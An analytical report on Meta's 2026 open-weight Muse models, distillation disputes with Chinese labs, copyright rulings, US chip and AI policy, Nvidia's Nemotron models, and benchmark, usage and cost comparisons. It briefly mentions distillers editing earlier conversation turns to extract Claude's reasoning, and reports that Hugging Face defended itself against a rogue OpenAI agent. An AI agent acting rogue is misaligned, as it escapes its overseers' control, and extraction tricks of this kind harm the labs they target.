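People do learn this way. A chef may taste a rival's soup, work out what is in it and cook it at home. AI companies rely on a similar idea when they train on other people's books and websites. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's complaint, many commenters enjoyed the irony that the company had recently paid authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

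But the principle doesn't cover how the observer gained access. If the restaurant has banned the chef and he sends thousands of disguised diners to bring him samples, he may still be entitled to cook the soup, but the restaurant has good reason to complain about the disguises.

It also leaves out who pays to develop the original model. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens each, it collected 26 billion tokens. At $15 per million, which Anthropic has charged for its mid-sized models, they would cost $390,000. A lab has less reason to spend billions on a model if a rival can copy some of its best skills for a few hundred thousand dollars. But, as Sokhansanj argues, labs that learn from everyone else would become even more dominant if they could forbid others to learn from them.

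Zuckerberg's request could mean two things. Washington could decline to pass new laws against distillation, which would leave Meta bound by the labs' current terms. Or it could pass a law that overrides those terms, so that any paying customer could train models on the outputs it receives. Only the second would give American open models the help he says they need, but he doesn't say he wants it. Such a law would also be hard to limit to Americans, so Chinese labs might gain the same right.

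Meta's own early Llama licences didn't let people train other language models on Llama's outputs. Muse Glimmer's licence fully allows this, while Muse Spark Open's reportedly attaches conditions to outputs.

Meta has been stricter about its websites. Facebook's terms forbid people to collect data automatically without permission, and Meta sued to stop a company called Bright Data from copying public pages in bulk. A federal judge ruled against Meta in January 2024 because its terms didn't cover visitors who weren't logged in.

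Muse Wonder, Meta's closed flagship, would be the hardest test of Zuckerberg's position. If he means what he wrote, Meta should let OpenAI and DeepSeek train on the model's answers, but he doesn't offer that in the essay.

### Do foreign labs have an advantage in training data?

Zuckerberg doesn't name the "many additional restrictions on training data" he has in mind. He probably means copyright above all, since authors have sued Meta over the books it used for Llama. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training AI models on authors' books was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

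In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic then agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour because the authors had too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. But he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

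These rulings left American labs with real uncertainty but more freedom than Zuckerberg's complaint suggests. Anthropic's bill was so large because it had downloaded pirated copies. Buying the same 500,000 books at $20 each would have cost $10 million, plus the cost of scanning them.

Foreign developers can face such rules too. China's 2023 regulations for public generative AI services require lawful sources of training data, respect for intellectual property and, where the law demands it, consent for personal information. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It applies to Chinese and American companies alike if they offer their models in Europe, so Washington couldn't exempt Meta from those requirements. Some countries are more permissive. Japan, for example, has allowed most training on copyrighted works since 2019.

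The Chinese companies' advantage is mainly that copyright is harder to enforce against them. An American novelist would struggle to find out what DeepSeek copied in Hangzhou, and US copyright law generally doesn't apply to copying abroad, though it does apply to products sold in America. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video generator.

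Zuckerberg has identified a real difference, but he considers only one way to remove it, which is for the US to let its own developers copy more, at the expense of authors. The US could instead make foreign developers who sell in America follow the same rules.

### What Washington did

The government went furthest on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Previously, a company in Beijing could rent such chips in a data centre abroad. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that in early December congressional leaders were about to add to the annual defence bill a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

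Anthropic also wants tight export controls, but draws the opposite conclusion about distillation. It argues that a Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips can still extract skills from models trained on such chips, so the US undermines its own controls if it tolerates distillation. Zuckerberg doesn't address the conflict between his two requests.

The government had largely done what Zuckerberg wanted on foreign models. By mid-October it hadn't imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models or put their makers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. It relied on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

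Congress was less receptive on distillation. In April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract American models and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). It apparently hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

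The bill does not threaten the way Meta made Muse Glimmer. The White House has also been careful to defend ordinary distillation, which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called a "vital part" of creating open models. But Meta lacks permission to train on its rivals' closed models, and neither the bill nor the White House has provided it.

Even that permission might be less useful than it seems, because labs can limit what outsiders observe. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had used to extract Claude's reasoning.

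Zuckerberg had the most direct influence on how labs check their own models. On 29 September, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it.

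According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Zuckerberg had announced a similar arrangement for Meta in August and encouraged other labs to copy it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

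The accord suits Meta well because it adds outside checks without a fixed waiting period before each release, but that may not last. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation.

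## Did the releases close the gap with Chinese open-weight models?

Muse Spark Open brought American open-weight models much closer to China's best in October 2026, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI pulled ahead again three weeks later. Among models small enough for a home computer, an American lab other than Meta or Nvidia had roughly caught up with Chinese labs by December. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads by 2025, and early signs don't suggest Muse Glimmer reversed this. Neither country's models are clearly cheaper.

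### Nvidia's release a day later

Nvidia released its own small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 11 August, the day after Muse Glimmer. The mixture-of-experts model has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026). The model handles only text, and its licence, OpenMDW-1.1, allows commercial use without significant restrictions.

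Nvidia designed the model for speed. It scored 24 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 35 for Muse Glimmer and 32 for Qwen3.6 35B A3B, an Alibaba model with a similar number of active parameters. It scored 24% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with Muse Glimmer's 51.7%. But it generated nearly 670 tokens a second on a hosted test service and took about half a minute per index task, while the Alibaba model took three and a half minutes.

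A fast, weaker model can be useful in a larger system. An agent that sorts a company's email could use Lightning for routine messages and send difficult ones to a stronger model. NVIDIA released a free program for this kind of routing on the same day.

Some coverage presented the two releases as an American answer to China, including Performance Golf's *Meta and Nvidia Launch Open-Source AI Models to Compete with Chinese Labs* (2026), an AI-written news summary that wrongly lists Muse Spark 1.2 as already open. The more careful Reuters report in Geo News described Chinese start-ups as leading in open-weight models, with Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

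Meta and Nvidia were trying to compete with Chinese open-weight models, but neither had caught up. Muse Glimmer scored slightly below Alibaba's older Qwen3.6-27B on the index, and Lightning scored 14 points below it. Within a week, Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52.

### Why a chip seller publishes models

Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hiring more than 100 of its engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nvidia wants the engineers to build an open model that can compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3. An analyst quoted in the article explains that Nvidia earns money when people run AI models on its chips, so it benefits if more companies can get a good model for free.

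That is a lot of money for something Nvidia plans to give away, but it could pay off. Assuming a profit of $20,000 on each data-centre chip, Nvidia would recover the $6 billion if the model led customers to buy 300,000 extra chips.

This doesn't fully explain why Nvidia needs its own models, because the company also profits when people run Chinese ones. Three days after it released Lightning, Nvidia was promoting Qwen3.8-27B as a "frontier-quality" coding model for its graphics cards. One likely reason is that Nvidia wants insurance in case Washington restricts Chinese models or Chinese labs design their next ones for Chinese chips. Nvidia can also make sure that its own models suit its hardware. For example, it released Lightning in its own 4-bit format.

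Customers who run their own models may also be better for Nvidia than a few giant AI labs, which can negotiate lower prices or, like Google, design their own chips. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) connects Nvidia's December slogan, "own your own intelligence", with falling rental prices for its chips in Asia. If cloud companies there earn less per chip, they will probably buy fewer, so Nvidia has more reason to look for other buyers.

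Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presents the same strategy as a matter of national interest. In July he promoted an open letter arguing that the US should build an open AI ecosystem that spreads into every sector. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatures largely follow the companies' interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models. In the Chinese commentary *美国AI开放权重呼声升高，中国模型竞争力促成双轨战略* (2026), Huxiu expects the US to use closed models for revenue and open ones to win over developers.

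### How the largest models compare

The table shows scores on the Intelligence Index from mid-July to early September. Artificial Analysis slightly revised the index in early August, after testing Kimi K3, so a difference of a point or two means little.

| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | China | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (then closed) | Meta | US | 57 |
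| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 52 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | US | 35 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | US | 24 |

Muse Spark Open would probably have scored about 56. Because it came out after the newer Muse Spark 1.3, some people suspected that Meta's extra safety training had "broken" the model. Lambert thinks it is a safer version of Muse Spark 1.2 and estimates the loss at one point.

Lambert's own ranking from 17 October similarly places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Lambert concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half. Before that week, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one.

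Muse Spark Open compares less favorably with Qwen3.8 27B, because it has 30 times as many parameters but would have been only about four points ahead. A larger model usually knows more facts, which matters for some work. But a company that mainly needs a coding agent should try the Qwen model first.

Meta could have matched the best Chinese open model if it had released the weights sooner. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, the model tied with Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 didn't come out until 18 August. By the time Meta released the weights on 15 October, Kimi K3 was three months old and GLM-5.3 was nearly two months old. So part of the gap came from Meta's decision to keep the model closed for ten weeks.

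Lambert ranks Meta's closed Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. The US would easily lead in open-weight models if these companies published their weights, but they have little reason to give away their most valuable products. Chinese labs do publish their weights, although US agencies accuse several of distilling American models without permission.

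Moonshot then moved ahead again. On 23 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models, open or closed, and expected it to lead the open ones. By 5 November, three weeks after Muse Spark Open came out, Moonshot had published the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Muse Spark Open is much easier to run than Kimi K3.1 Pro, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "3T-class", which means about three trillion parameters. At 4.5 bits each, they would take up:

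3 trillion × 4.5 / 8 ≈ 1.7 terabytes

That would fill most of the memory on four 512 GB Mac Studios, while the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open fits on two. A hospital that wants to keep everything on its own machines might reasonably choose Meta's model even though it is weaker.

But one Chinese rival, GLM-5.2, is slightly smaller than Muse Spark Open and already ran on a single older Mac. Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open is the first model "in its class" to run on a desktop therefore depends heavily on how one defines the class. If GLM-5.3 is about the same size as GLM-5.2, the hospital could get a better model without buying more hardware.

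### Is it the most capable American open model?

Meta called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date", which was almost certainly true in October. Lambert, who criticises the model's licence, agreed. The older American models were far behind. On the August index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 24 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 26, both below even Muse Glimmer.

The main new competitor was Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. Reflection announced Beam's scores in the same week, but Lambert considers Muse Spark Open smarter, and Meta released its weights first. The French company Mistral also announced a strong model, Mistral Large 4, but did not release the weights immediately.

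Meta's claim probably still held in early December. Lambert had heard rumours of more strong American open models, so a new competitor could appear at any time. But Nvidia's next large model, Nemotron 4 Super, wasn't ready. Although Martindale's headline uses the word "debuting", Nvidia gives the release date as early 2027. The company promises that the model will generate tokens five times faster, but that doesn't show whether it will be more capable than Muse Spark Open.

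Even if the claim is true, it leaves out the comparison with Chinese models, which matters more to most users. A developer in Nairobi choosing a free model has no reason to consider only American ones. The claim matters more to a US government contractor, which may not be allowed to use Chinese models. For that contractor, the best available open model improved greatly in October.

### Small models

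The gap for small models has almost closed, but not because of the August releases. By early December, Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, was about level with Alibaba's best small models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, while Muse Glimmer was well behind.

Small models matter for competition because many people can run them. nezhar (2026) suggests in *August 2026.3* that about 30 billion parameters is becoming the default size for open models because that is enough for real agent work. In August, Qwen, Meta and Nvidia all released models of about this size within a week.

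American companies can also compete more easily at this size. A 30-billion-parameter model costs much less to train than one with 800 billion, and a company that gives it away can keep selling access to its flagship. American labs also own some of the world's strongest models, which they can use to train smaller ones.

A strong teacher model isn't enough to close the gap. Muse Glimmer was trained with a version of Muse Spark as its teacher, and Muse Spark 1.2 was about as good as Kimi K3, but Muse Glimmer finished well behind Qwen3.8 27B.

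### Who uses the models?

Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and online communities. Huxiu reports that Qwen passed Llama in downloads on Hugging Face in September 2025.

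Downloads are only a rough guide to use, partly because an automatic testing system may download the same small model hundreds of times. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, measures use more directly. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of its weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the whole year, they averaged about 13%, roughly the same as open models from everywhere else.

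OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the shares among ordinary businesses may be quite different. All these figures also predate Meta's return, so they show how far behind Meta was but not whether it has caught up.

Lambert is optimistic about Muse Spark Open. Lambert writes that Western open models repeatedly get far more use than Chinese ones that perform equally well for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. The article gives no figures for this. If the claim is right, Meta can win users without matching Kimi or GLM, as long as customers who would prefer an American supplier don't have to give up too much performance.

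The evidence from small models only partly supports Lambert's observation. In November, Google's Gemma 4 31B had as many hosting companies as the much stronger Qwen3.8 27B, which fits. But Muse Glimmer had far fewer, although it was also American and better than Gemma.

Perplexity, an American AI company, also chose a Chinese model for the kind of work Meta had designed Muse Glimmer to do. On 25 August it launched Portable Computer, an agent that runs on Nvidia's DGX Spark and connects to the user's email and files. According to Nvidia, the agent uses a version of Qwen 3.8 27B that Perplexity trained further, with a version based on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to follow. Perplexity is only one company, but it could have used Muse Glimmer, which had been out for two weeks, and apparently preferred a stronger model from China and a faster one from Nvidia.

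Fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work may be another reason to choose Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face used one to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent in July because closed models restricted it, according to Geo News. Muse Spark Open could compete for such customers, unless its extra safety training also restricts cybersecurity work.

### What they cost

The best Chinese open models are no longer always cheap, despite their reputation. The table shows the average cost per task in the Intelligence Index, using figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) for July and Artificial Analysis (2026) for September.

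| Model | Weights | Month | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | July | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | Closed | September | $0.55 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Open | September | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Closed | September | $0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | Closed | September | $1.23 |

GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 in July and $0.95 in September, so small differences between the two months aren't meaningful. But Meta's closed model was clearly cheaper than Kimi K3 and somewhat cheaper than GLM-5.3, which scored one point lower. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, about three and a half times Meta's price of $4.25.

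Muse Spark Open would also cost about $0.55 per task if a hosting company charged Meta's prices and the model used as many tokens as Muse Spark 1.3. That would be competitive with GLM-5.3 but nearly 14 times as expensive as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company processing a million simple documents would probably still choose DeepSeek. But hosts set their own prices for open models, and competition may bring the cost down. Larger hosts may have to pay Meta for a licence, which would limit how far prices can fall.

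Nvidia's Lightning is far cheaper than any of the large models. One reseller listed it in August at $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At that rate, a thousand requests, each with 20,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer, would cost $2, compared with $33.50 for Muse Spark at Meta's July prices.

For people who run a small model at home, the main drawback is waiting for answers. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, NVIDIA reports more than 200 tokens a second for Muse Glimmer and 131 for Qwen3.8-27B, both using a method that guesses several tokens at once. Qwen also writes much more before it answers. Muse Glimmer therefore answers sooner, though this saves little time when the answer is wrong.

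Chinese competition has also helped people who never use a Chinese model. TechCentral.ie reports that cheap open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot pushed American companies to lower their prices and build cheaper models of their own.
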